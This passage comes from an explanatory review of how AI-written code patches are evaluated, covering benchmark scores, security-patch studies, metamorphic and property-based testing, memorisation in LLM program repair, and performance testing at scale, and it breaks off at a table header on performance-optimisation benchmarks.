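In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November, lists Claude Fable 5.2 highest on the new version, at 49.1%. The two versions are different benchmarks, so comparing these scores doesn't show how much models improved between June and November. If the new version still gives partial credit for code style and other qualities that don't block a merge, 49.1% also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge about half of the patches. The score does show that the best current models often fall short of what maintainers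 want, even though older benchmarks are nearly saturated.

### Security patches

A security patch can seem to work because it stops the one attack its author had in mind. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,080 patches that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote for six recently disclosed security flaws, each of which needed changes in several places. The researchers sometimes deliberately gave the models the kind of wrong information a hurried bug report might contain.

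| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw with no other material change | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

When the models received only correct information, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%. More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the weakness but left the weakness itself in place. According to 1Password, 17% of patches fixed the underlying flaw robustly. *P2Patch* (2026), which used a different method, also found that in 41% of its runs, a security patch passed the check used to develop it but later proved incomplete.

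The 1Password percentages cover every patch the models attempted, not just those that passed a test suite, so they are not comparable with the SWE-bench figures. They are also less certain than they look, because models graded the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, points out that the full paper reports only 65.9% agreement between the model graders and human reviewers. One of the official fixes the graders used as a reference was faulty. The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would have done better on the same flaws. 1Password acknowledges that the limits it set may have reduced the models' performance.

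### Which faults need a future input

The patches in these studies passed their tests and failed some later check, but would not all cause trouble at the same time.

Some patches that pass the tests would fail in ordinary use soon after the merge. One SWE-ABS task concerned a Django button that saves a copy of a record. The patch was supposed to show the button to users with permission to add records, instead of users with permission to change them. An agent's patch required both permissions, so users who could add records but not change them would not see the button.

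Other patches are already wrong but cause no trouble until someone supplies a particular valid input, such as a numeric password, a file that spells "No" with one capital, or a list whose duplicates are not adjacent. None of these studies measured how often real users supply the inputs that their tests try, so a 20% rejection rate does not mean that a patch has a 20% chance of causing a failure.

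A few patches are right for every input and become wrong only when someone edits the code. Lu and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to create one helper function for printing all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The helper currently writes there too, so the result is the same. If a developer later changes the helper to write to a log file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. No test of the current output could reveal this, so FrontierCode has a blocking criterion for it. Sending the whole message through the helper would have taken no more code.

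## Metamorphic testing when the right output is unknown

PatchDiff and SWE-ABS used reference patches to find wrong agent patches. A project that asks an agent to fix a new bug has no reference patch, and people can work out the right output by hand only for small inputs. Testers can run the program on any input but have no practical way to tell whether the output is right, which they call the oracle problem.

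In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. A tester can easily check that the roads on the route exist, but checking that no other route is shorter means solving the problem again. Many testers therefore only watch for crashes. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,068 test programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs. They found that 81.1% of the programs never checked whether the library's results were right.

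Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's answers are consistent with each other. For example, suppose a program finds the shortest distance between two places on a map where every road runs both ways. The distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*. If the program reports 34 in one direction and 30 in the other, the tester knows it has a bug without knowing the true distance.

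### How a metamorphic test works

A metamorphic test has four steps:

1. Run the program on a source input, which can come from an existing test.
2. Change the source input by a fixed rule to make a follow-up input.
3. Run the same program on the follow-up input.
4. Check that the two outputs are related in the way the rule requires.

The rule and the required relation together form a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey that Chen co-wrote, define it formally. Let *f* be a function that takes inputs from a set *X* and gives outputs in a set *Y*. A metamorphic relation *R* covers at least two inputs and their outputs:

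*R* ⊂ *X*ⁿ × *Y*ⁿ, with *n* ≥ 2

The first *k* inputs are source inputs, and the tester builds the rest from them, sometimes also using the source outputs. *R* must be a necessary condition, meaning every correct program satisfies it. A program that violates *R* therefore has a fault, but one that satisfies it may still be wrong.

In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) writes the usual form of a metamorphic relation as *R*ᵢ ⇒ *R*ₒ, meaning that if the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. For example, if *x*₁ = −*x*₂, then *x*₁² = *x*₂². Once someone has thought of the relation, a computer can check it on millions of inputs.

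Chen, Cheung and Yiu originally wanted to get more out of tests that pass. One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. It has a bug that makes it skip an item whenever it moves to the right-hand half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly reports that 25 is in position 6, so that test alone would miss the bug. But if 25 is in position 6, its neighbours 18 and 40 must be in positions 5 and 7, and the program reports that neither is in the list.

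### Doubling a list

If a second copy of a list *L* follows the first, every item in the second copy has already appeared, so `unique` must give the same result as before:

unique(*L* + *L*) = unique(*L*)

Here `+` joins two lists. For *L* = `[3, 1]`, Version A returns `[3, 1]`. The doubled list is `[3, 1, 3, 1]`, which has no equal neighbours, so Version A returns all four items. The two results differ, which shows that Version A is wrong without anyone having to supply the right answer for either list. Versions B and C return `[3, 1]` for both lists.

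Doubling the input also makes today's test more useful. Version A passes on `[3, 3, 1]`, but it returns `[3, 1, 3, 1]` for the doubled list `[3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1]`. It breaks the relation on every list with at least two different values, so almost any random list would reveal the fault.

But a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the relation. So does any function that removes the duplicates correctly and then wrongly applies a further step *h*, such as sorting the items or dropping the last one. The test then compares *h*(unique(*L* + *L*)) with *h*(unique(*L*)), which are always equal because *h* receives the same list both times.

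More relations can fill such gaps. Appending a new item *x* to *L* should add *x* to the end of the result, and appending an item that *L* already contains should leave the result unchanged.

| Function | Doubling the list | Appending a new item | Appending a repeated item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | breaks it | satisfies it | breaks it |
| Always returns an empty list | satisfies it | breaks it | satisfies it |
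| Removes duplicates, then sorts | satisfies it | breaks it | satisfies it |
| Keeps the last appearance | satisfies it | satisfies it | breaks it |

The two appending relations catch all four wrong functions. They would catch any other wrong function that returns an empty list for an empty list. Appending items one at a time to an empty list can produce any list, so a function that obeys both relations at every step must give the right result at the end.

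That guarantee requires the relations to hold for every list, but a tester can try only some. If the tester generates only lists of numbers, Version C passes every test but still stops with an error on dictionaries. Version B also passes, because these relations compare only outputs, not running time. A relation between input size and running time can detect that kind of fault.

### Property-based and differential testing

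In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. The rule may concern a single run. For example, the output of `unique` should contain no value twice, and Version A breaks this rule on `[3, 1, 3]`. A metamorphic relation involves at least two runs. The two methods overlap, since a property-based tool can generate random lists and check the doubling relation on each.

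When a complete check of a single run takes little work, it is usually a better choice than a metamorphic relation. For `unique`, the check is that the output contains the same values as the input, once each, in order of first appearance. The shortest-route program has no complete check that is this easy, so relations are more useful there.

Differential testing, which PatchDiff uses, needs a second version of the program. Metamorphic testing needs only one, and if the relation is valid, a failure always means the program under test is wrong. Metamorphic testing may also find a mistake that both versions share, which differential testing can't.

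### Testing the patch or testing the model

Researchers use the term "metamorphic testing" for two experiments on AI-written repairs. One changes the inputs to the patched program to check whether the patch is correct. The other changes the code or issue text given to the model, without changing its meaning, to see whether the model can still repair the bug.

Two faults described earlier show how metamorphic testing could check a patch without needing the developers' own patch. For the SWE-ABS patch that didn't recognise "No" as a missing value, a tester could change the capitalisation in any valid file and require the program to read the same data. For CodeStory's SymPy patch, a tester could require SymPy to accept or reject the same coordinates whether automatic evaluation is on or off.

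To test the model instead, a researcher might rename a variable in a buggy function, or turn a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop, and ask for the repair again. If the model's repairs depend on what the code does, it should fix both forms equally often. If it fixes only the original, it may be relying on familiar names or on a fix from its training data. But this experiment can't show that a patch is brittle, because a model could consistently write Version A, which is wrong, however the researcher words the request.

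In metamorphic prompt testing, one of the methods that Zheng and colleagues survey, the tester paraphrases the task, has a model write a program for each wording, and compares what the programs do. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison won't reveal a fault when every program leaves out the same case.

### Seven models on rewritten Java bugs

Early work found models very sensitive to rewritten code. In *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared 500 solutions to programming contest problems to see how people write the same thing differently, and identified nine kinds of rewriting. They applied these to buggy code and asked four models, including Llama 3 and Mistral Large, to repair it. On average, 34.4% to 48.5% of the rewritten programs exposed unstable repairs. Some of the rewriting was rather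 artificial, such as adding irrelevant comments and unused variables.

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, kept to changes that people had rated as natural. Their tool made nine kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Rename a function, a parameter or a variable (three kinds) | `total` becomes `result` |
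| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | the loop's counter moves to separate lines |
| Reverse an `if` | negate the condition and swap the two branches |
| Nest an `else if` | the second `if` moves inside the `else` block |
| Swap the sides of an equality | `a == b` becomes `b == a` |
| Swap the sides of a comparison | `a > b` becomes `b < a` |
| Expand an increment | `i++` becomes `i += 1` |

De Koning and colleagues used bugs confined to a single function, taken from two collections. Defects4J is a widely used set of 854 bugs from established Java projects, and its fixes have been public for years. GitBug-Java contains 199 bugs from 2023. Each model received the buggy function, its documentation, one failing test and the error it produced. The researchers prompted each model ten times with the original code and ten times with the rewritten code. A prompt succeeded if it produced at least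 one patch that passed all the project's tests. The three closed models could offer five patches per prompt and the four open ones only one, so the two groups' success rates are not comparable.

| Model | Bug collection | Bugs | Success on original code | Success on rewritten code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Defects4J | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | Defects4J | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
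| GPT-4o mini | Defects4J | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Defects4J | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Defects4J | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Defects4J | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | Defects4J | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GitBug-Java | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | GitBug-Java | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% | +1.8 |
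| GPT-4o mini | GitBug-Java | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% | −8.7 |

All seven drops on Defects4J were statistically significant, but none of the changes on GitBug-Java were. Nesting an `else if` had the clearest effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Renaming usually did harm only when combined with a structural change, though Gemma 2 was sensitive to renaming alone.

The way De Koning and colleagues selected bugs exaggerates the falls in success rate on rewritten code. They counted only bugs that a model had fixed in at least one of its ten attempts on the original code, and they used the same attempts to calculate the original success rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing each bug, in both the original and the rewritten code. Bugs it never fixes in ten attempts on the original code drop out, so its average on that code rises to 0.1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 15%. Its average for the remaining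 bugs on the rewritten code is still 10%, so the success rate appears to fall by about five points even though rewriting made no difference.

If the true rate is 6.1%, the same formula gives 13.1% on the original code, so selection could explain nearly all of StarCoder2's fall. Selection matters less for models that fix most of their bugs most of the time. It also can't explain the most extreme cases, such as a bug in the Jsoup library that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed in all ten attempts on the original code and in none of the ten on the rewritten code.

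### Did the models remember the fixes?

De Koning and colleagues suspected that models had seen the Defects4J bugs and their fixes during training. They measured how familiar each model was with the original code using its negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens)

A token is a short piece of text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A low result from the calculation means that the model found the code easy to predict, as it would if it had memorised the code. The calculation requires the model's probabilities, so De Koning and colleagues could do it only for the four open models.

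All four models' success rates fell most on the code most familiar to them. Within the more familiar half of the bugs, the correlation between the NLL and the change in success rate ranged from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 to 0.40 for StarCoder2, where 1 is a perfect correlation. StarCoder2's result was not statistically significant because the model had fixed so few bugs.

These correlations are modest, although the paper's abstract calls them strong. They fit the idea that models remembered some fixes, but code can also be easy to predict because it is simple or conventional. For three of the four models, the falls grew again on the least familiar code, which memorisation can't explain.

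The steadier results on GitBug-Java are also consistent with memorisation, since newer bugs have had less time to spread across the web. But De Koning and colleagues put the closed models' training cut-offs at October and November 2023, so the models could have seen these bugs too. The samples of 15 to 37 bugs are too small to rule out a fall of a few points.

A score on old public bugs may overstate how well a model repairs a company's private code. The size of the gap in current models is unknown, because the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The models also answered a single prompt about a single function, whereas an agent can run the tests and try again.

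### Where relations come from

Some relations come from mathematics, such as the two-way distance, and others from the written task, such as the doubling relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu started from mistakes that programmers often make in a given type of program and designed follow-up inputs to expose them. Finding good relations takes effort, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a long-standing obstacle to wider use of the method.

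A relation can sound right and still be false. For `unique`, one example is that reversing the input reverses the output. This holds for `[3, 1]` and any other list without duplicates, but not for `[3, 1, 3]`. Reversing that list leaves it unchanged, so the right output is `[3, 1]` both times, whereas the relation requires `[1, 3]` for the follow-up. Versions B and C break the relation, but Version A satisfies it on every list because merging equal neighbours works the same way in both directions. A tool that inferred relations from Version A's runs would therefore accept this one and later reject the correct code.

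Language models can now write metamorphic relations in bulk. Qian and colleagues had three models write 3,475 of them for ten open-source libraries, and two of the researchers checked each one by hand. They kept 77.3% and rejected the rest as duplicates, false, or impossible to turn into a test. They kept 82.9% of the relations from DeepSeek-V3.2, 77.3% from GPT-4.1 and 71.1% from GLM-4-Plus. Prompt style made little difference.

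The models then turned relations into 12,351 test programs, of which 50.4% were usable. About 14% of the total did not compile. Another 35% compiled but failed a trial run, nearly always because they reported errors too often. Qian and colleagues treated frequent errors as a sign of a false alarm. That rule is sensible for mature libraries but could be a bad one for a fresh agent patch, because it would discard the best test for a patch like Version A, on which a valid relation would report errors constantly.

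Some false relations passed all these checks. One required that adding spaces and blank lines to the end of a YAML file, a common format for settings, should not change what a program reads from it. This holds for most YAML files, but some end in a block of text that absorbs the extra whitespace. The test crashed 141 times in three hours, all because of this mistake. Qian and colleagues explained the problem to ChatGPT with an example, and it corrected the test for similar files, but the new version still crashed 162 times. Because false relations can also cause crashes, the total of 1,528 distinct crashes from the usable programs is not a count of bugs in the libraries.

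False alarms are also common when the outputs are ordinary language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Many relations in this field require two answers to mean the same thing, but different answers can both be right. A model asked how David Bowie is related to "Space Oddity" could reasonably answer "singer" or "author". Terragni expects fewer false alarms with code, because a computer can compile and run it.

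### Relations that come with a proof

Some fields have relations that mathematicians have already proved. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses them to check a language model's translations of planning problems into equations for a solver, a program that finds the best plan.

Suppose a builder needs 10 loads of gravel. Supplier P charges 5 per load and supplier Q charges 8, and each can deliver at most 6 loads. The cheapest plan buys 6 loads from P and 4 from Q:

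6 × 5 + 4 × 8 = 62

If P can deliver more, the lowest possible cost can't go up, because the old plan is still allowed. This holds for every correct set of equations, so if the cost goes up, the equations are wrong. Li and Hai prove a set of such relations, including what must happen when a price becomes prohibitive or when every requirement drops to zero.

They also prove which errors the relations can't detect. Suppose the language model confuses its units and makes P's price ten times too high. The solver then chooses 6 loads from Q and 4 from P, at a cost of 6 × 8 + 4 × 50 = 248. This is wrong, but the total still changes in the right direction when the tester changes any single number. For example, raising P's price never lowers the total.

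A relation that swaps the two suppliers' prices does expose the error. The suppliers have the same delivery limit, so the swap should leave the lowest cost unchanged. With the correct equations it stays at 62, but the faulty ones turn P's new price of 8 into 80, and the cost rises to 6 × 5 + 4 × 80 = 350.

Every relation in the set misses two other kinds of error. In the first, the language model multiplies all the prices by ten. The equations still give the best plan, so this error is harmless to anyone who only needs the plan. In the second, the model adds an unnecessary restriction that has no effect on any of the inputs tried but could matter on others.

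Li and Hai tested these predictions on 326 correct sets of equations and 6,947 copies with one planted fault each. Their relations raised no false alarms on the correct sets. An earlier method, which raises an alarm if an extreme change in a limit barely affects the answer, wrongly flagged 54.9% of them. It fails whenever a resource is plentiful, because changing a limit that isn't reached doesn't change the answer. The relations caught 38.8% of the errors in the scale of a single number, nearly all through exchanges. As predicted, they caught none of the cases where all the prices were scaled together or a restriction had no effect.

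Missing restrictions are the most worrying case when testing agent patches this way. The relations detected 42.9% of them when Li and Hai had a separate, correct statement of the problem's structure, but none when the structure had to come from the equations under test, because deleting a restriction also deletes the evidence that it should be there. A tester who derives relations from a patch's code rather than from the issue would have the same difficulty detecting a requirement that the agent forgot.

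A proof of the relation also doesn't help if the tester applies it to the wrong number. In realistic use, a language model has to read the problem and label each number, for example as a price or a limit. In one experiment, 562 sets of equations gave the right answer, but the tests flagged 155 of them. About 23% of those flags pointed to real defects that the right answer had hidden, and the other 77% came from wrong labels. Li and Hai then skipped any test whose label conflicted with how the equations used the number. This cut the flags from 155 to 13, but it also cut the share of wrong equations that the tests caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

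Asking another language model to judge the equations finds more errors than checking metamorphic relations, but it also raises more false alarms. On a sample of 132 faulty and 60 correct sets of equations, DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged 91.7% of the faulty sets and 20% of the correct ones. The relations flagged 47.7% of the faulty sets and none of the correct ones. Li and Hai suggest acting first on the errors found by the relations and treating the model's judgments as advice.

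### Evidence from whole repositories

Two recent projects apply meaning-preserving changes to whole repositories, but both test the agent rather than its patches. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a system that disguises the repositories in SWE-bench to separate what agents have learned from what they have memorised. The system converts the agent's edits to the disguised code back into a patch for the original repository, so that the patch can be graded with the usual tests.

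*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) randomly samples rewritten versions of a repository. Agents' results vary between runs even on identical code, so the experiment pairs runs on original and rewritten code to separate the effect of rewriting from chance. In these runs, robustness varied across models, the programs that run them, and repositories.

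Metamorphic tests of the patches that agents write for whole repositories are much harder to find. Of the 93 studies in Zheng and colleagues' survey, 70 use metamorphic testing to examine language models or systems built on them, 34 use language models to help with metamorphic testing, and some do both. There seems to be no good estimate yet of how many passing agent patches a set of metamorphic relations would reject, or how many of those rejections would be false alarms. The relations suggested above for SymPy and the missing-value file would probably have exposed those faults, but a relation is much easier to think of after seeing the fault.

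## Larger inputs and changed environments

Versions B and C of `unique` both return the right list when given a list of numbers, so relations that compare only outputs can't distinguish them. A tester can distinguish them by timing both on a long list. This is an example of a scale test, which gives a patch much larger inputs than the existing tests do and checks that the program still returns the right answer within acceptable limits on time and memory.

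### How code fails on large inputs

Memory use can grow as steeply as Version B's running time. A program that stores the result of comparing every item with every other item needs *n*² entries for *n* items. At eight bytes per entry, that is 8 megabytes for 1,000 items but 80 gigabytes for 100,000. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, reports that language models often reserve memory without checking whether the machine could supply it, and often use brute-force methods that exceed time limits.

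Numbers can also outgrow the space a program reserves for them. Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits and go up to 2,147,483,647. If a sum goes past that, it wraps around to a negative number. In 2006, Joshua Bloch described how this had broken the binary search that Bloch had written for Java's standard library. Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle of the range that could still contain it. The faulty line calculates the middle position:

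```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

Suppose a binary search has narrowed to positions 1,000,000,000 to 1,400,000,000. The sum of the two positions should be 2.4 billion, but it overflows a 32-bit integer and becomes −1,894,967,296. Half of that is still negative, so the program crashes when it uses the result as an array index. The bug appears only in arrays of about a billion elements or more, and it went unnoticed for about nine years. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids it with no extra complexity. A tester can find the bug without a billion-element array by moving the calculation into its own function and testing it directly on those two positions.

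Python's integers grow as needed, so arithmetic that is safe in Python can overflow when someone translates it into Java or C++. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of how fast translated code runs, discards test inputs that produce different results across languages for reasons like this. That keeps its timing comparisons fair but removes the inputs that would expose an overflow.

Outside services impose other limits. Companies that host language models restrict the length of each request and reply, and how often a customer can send requests. A program that summarises documents may pass all its tests on short documents, then receive an error or an incomplete reply for a long one. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends that programs set their own maximum reply length, waiting time and number of retries. Without a maximum waiting time, a slow request can hang indefinitely.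 Testers can check for these failures by replacing the service with a stand-in that rejects long requests and delays some replies.

### The doubling test

Version B makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons when all *n* items are different. At 100 million comparisons a second, twice the speed assumed earlier, that takes 5 milliseconds for a thousand items and about 83 minutes for a million.

A tester can detect this without waiting 83 minutes. The doubling test runs the program on inputs of size *n*, 2*n*, 4*n* and so on, and compares each running time with the previous one. The times below assume that Version C processes 20 million items a second.

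| Different items | Comparisons in Version B | Time, Version B | Time, Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5 ms | 0.05 ms |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 20 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 4,000 | 7,998,000 | 80 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 8,000 | 31,996,000 | 320 ms | 0.4 ms |

Each doubling quadruples Version B's time and doubles Version C's. If the time is roughly proportional to *n*ᵏ, doubling the input multiplies it by 2ᵏ, so

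*k* = log₂(time for 2*n* / time for *n*)

This gives *k* = 2 for Version B and *k* = 1 for Version C. A million items is 125 times as many as 8,000, so Version B's running time should increase by a factor of 125² = 15,625, from 0.32 seconds to 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes.

The doubling test is a metamorphic relation between input size and running time, so the tester doesn't need to know how long a correct program should take. But the inputs have to be large enough that processing them takes up most of the running time. If the program takes 100 milliseconds to start, Version B's first two runs take 105 and 120 milliseconds, and the ratio is 1.14 instead of 4. Version C's measured ratio will also differ from 2 at some sizes, because Python occasionally moves a growing dictionary to a larger block of memory.

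### Choosing inputs that are slow as well as large

Version B is slow only when the list contains many different items, so a tester who filled a long list with random digits would conclude that it was fast. Even Version C is slow if every item has the same hash, because the dictionary then has to compare the items one by one, and the time grows with *n*² again. This matters mainly if an attacker can choose the items.

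*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from programming contests. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program walks the whole path for each node. Random trees are shallow, so the program runs quickly enough even on large ones. It fails on a chain, a tree in which each node has at most one child, because the paths then have lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* − 1, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 steps, as in Version B.

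The HARDTESTGEN system finds such inputs automatically. A language model first writes ten small inputs directly. Models are bad at writing out huge valid inputs, so for larger ones the model writes short programs that generate them at random within the task's limits. For the hardest inputs, the model describes several flawed solutions, including brute-force ones, and works out when each would fail or run too slowly. It then writes a generator for each of those situations. Another program discards invalid inputs. The expected outputs come from human-written solutions, and the system keeps a set of outputs only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

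To check the tests, He and colleagues measured what share of the programs that passed were correct. For programs by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this share averaged 42% with the small inputs alone, 65% with the random inputs and 79% with the inputs aimed at flawed solutions. On the second-easiest group of tasks, the random inputs raised it only from 44% to 53%, while the targeted inputs raised it to 95%. For GPT-4o's programs, most of the gain came from the random inputs.

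Of the incorrect programs written by three models, 30.0% failed because they ran too slowly, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. The people and the models worked on different sets of problems. All three models date from 2024, so the gap may be different now.

### Setting time limits

HARDTESTGEN relies on existing solutions, which a new task doesn't have. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a slow, simple solution and several fast ones. It checks the fast solutions against the slow one on small inputs, then takes the majority output of those that pass as the correct answer for large inputs. For `unique`, Version B could check Version C on short lists, and Version C could then provide the answer for a million numbers. *UniCode* sets the time limit at three times the running time of the fastest valid solution. Adversarial tests, including very long inputs,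 lowered GPT-5's pass rate by 5.6 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 13.1, while random tests lowered them by only 2.3 and 1.5.

A time limit of three times the fastest solution's running time is sensible for a contest but too strict for most patches. The longer version of `unique` that handles both numbers and dictionaries might take four times as long as Version C, and few teams would reject it for that. A project can usually choose an input size at which good and bad methods have very different running times. With 100,000 different numbers, Version C takes about 5 milliseconds and Version B about 50 seconds. A limit of one second leaves a wide margin on both sides, and the test takes almost no time when the code is sound.

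*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with larger inputs in cal.com, an open-source scheduling program. A function that lists free appointments took about six seconds on hundreds of date ranges because it had one loop inside another. The agent Devin replaced the inner loop with a faster lookup and reported a time of about 70 milliseconds. It also added a test that builds up to 2,000 date ranges and fails if the function takes more than two seconds. A maintainer suggested one second instead. Either limit would catch a return to six seconds, but if the new code takes 70 milliseconds on the test, it could become ten times slower and still pass.

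### Noisy measurements

The same program can take different times on the same input, depending on what else the machine is doing. Qi and colleagues review experiments showing that such differences can be misleading. In one by Mytkowicz and colleagues, changing the order in which a tool joined the parts of a program turned an apparent speed-up into a slowdown. On rented cloud machines, Laaber and colleagues could detect a 10% slowdown only when they ran the old and new versions on the same machine in random order.

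Noise matters less in a doubling test, where the tester only has to distinguish a ratio of 4 from a ratio of 2. For smaller differences, the tester should alternate the two versions, repeat the runs and use a statistical test. The tester can also count the instructions the processor executes, since this count varies less between runs than the time does. But instruction counts don't reflect delays from slow memory or waiting for another program.

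Benchmarks of code speed often neglect noise and input size. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks, two of which had timed each program only once. Each task has an ordinary solution and one that the benchmark presents as faster. When Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, the supposedly faster one was significantly faster in only 94 tasks (6.11%).

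They then inspected 308 of the other tasks by hand. In 99 of them, the second solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those it was identical to the first. The remaining 209 had a better method, but the test inputs were too small to show its advantage. In one task, a program has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, while the faster one goes through pairs. The longest list in the tests had six numbers, which form 20 groups of three and 15 pairs. A list of 1,000 numbers would form about 166 million groups of three and 500,000 pairs.

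Le and colleagues had models write more demanding tests, which revealed a speed difference between solutions in about a quarter of 1,345 tasks where the original tests had shown none. Many older findings that model-written code runs about as fast as human-written code therefore rest on tests that couldn't have detected a difference.

### How fast are agents' patches?

In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared patches from four recent models with the developers' own patches. They started from 1,000 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench-Live, and kept those with a single fail-to-pass test that they could run repeatedly and that didn't read files or use the network. The comparison covers the 262 tasks that had at least two different correct patches, counting the developers' own.

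On the 211 of these tasks that all four models solved, the patches ran at almost the same speed as the developers'. GPT 5.6's patches needed 98.9% as many instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 99.1%, Claude Opus 5's 99.3% and Qwen 3.8 Max's 100.7%. These are geometric means, in which a patch that needs twice as many instructions cancels out one that needs half as many. In 42% of the 262 tasks, the correct patches differed by more than chance would explain, but the differences were usually tiny.

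That is good evidence that agents don't routinely slow down ordinary operations, but weak evidence about how running time grows with input size, because the measurements used the benchmark's existing tests. Peng and colleagues had to repeat the median test about 16,000 times to fill between four and eight seconds, so a single run took half a millisecond or less. Repeating `unique([3, 3, 1])` 16,000 times would not reveal that Version B is slow on long lists.

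Their measurements did expose one hidden problem. The astronomy library Astropy had deliberately stopped using a large component called `pkg_resources` to compare version numbers, which cut the library's loading time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. The change introduced a bug with versions such as "0.12dev". The developers and DeepSeek fixed it by trimming the version number before comparing it. GPT and Qwen went back to `pkg_resources`, and Claude used it only when the ordinary comparison failed. All the patches passed, but the test took 3.97 seconds with the developers' method, 5.49 with Claude's and 9.15 with GPT's and Qwen's. The extra time was a clue that these three agents had brought `pkg_resources` back.

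Newer models don't seem to write faster patches than older ones. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1 with V3.2. The later models solved more tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, differences in processor time were small and inconsistent, and the later models used slightly more memory. These measurements also came from the benchmark's ordinary tests.

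Results are less favourable in production, where code receives real inputs. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) followed C++ functions at Google for a year. In functions written mostly by AI, processor time rose to 1.31 times its starting level and memory use to 1.36 times. In functions written mostly by people, both rose to 1.25 times. The AI-written code contained about twice as many loops and used the company's optimised libraries less.

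Tran and colleagues compared functions that people had edited about equally often, and adjusted for the growth of the whole application. But they did not randomly assign functions to AI or to people, so people may have used AI more for features that were growing anyway. The AI tools also changed over the year in which the code was written, and they included simple autocomplete.

In a smaller experiment, Tran and colleagues had a model rewrite 50 functions and told it which kinds of inefficiency to avoid. Its average efficiency score rose from 0.294 to 0.385. A score of 0.5 means a rewrite is as efficient as the original function, so rewrites that were less efficient than the original still outnumbered those that were more efficient.

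### When the task is to make code faster

Several benchmarks compare how much an agent speeds up a program with how much an expert did. *GSO* (2025) gives the agent a codebase and a performance test. According to Epoch AI, an attempt succeeds if it achieves at least 95% of the human speed-up. The first agents tested solved under 5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter 2025 update, and several generations of models have been released since. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's and combines the results with a harmonic mean, which weights poor results heavily. An agent that matches the expert on nine tasks and achieves a tenth of the expert's speed-up on one other scores 10/(9 + 10), or 0.53.

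Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked whether the experts' speed-ups held on other computers by running 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own standard in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
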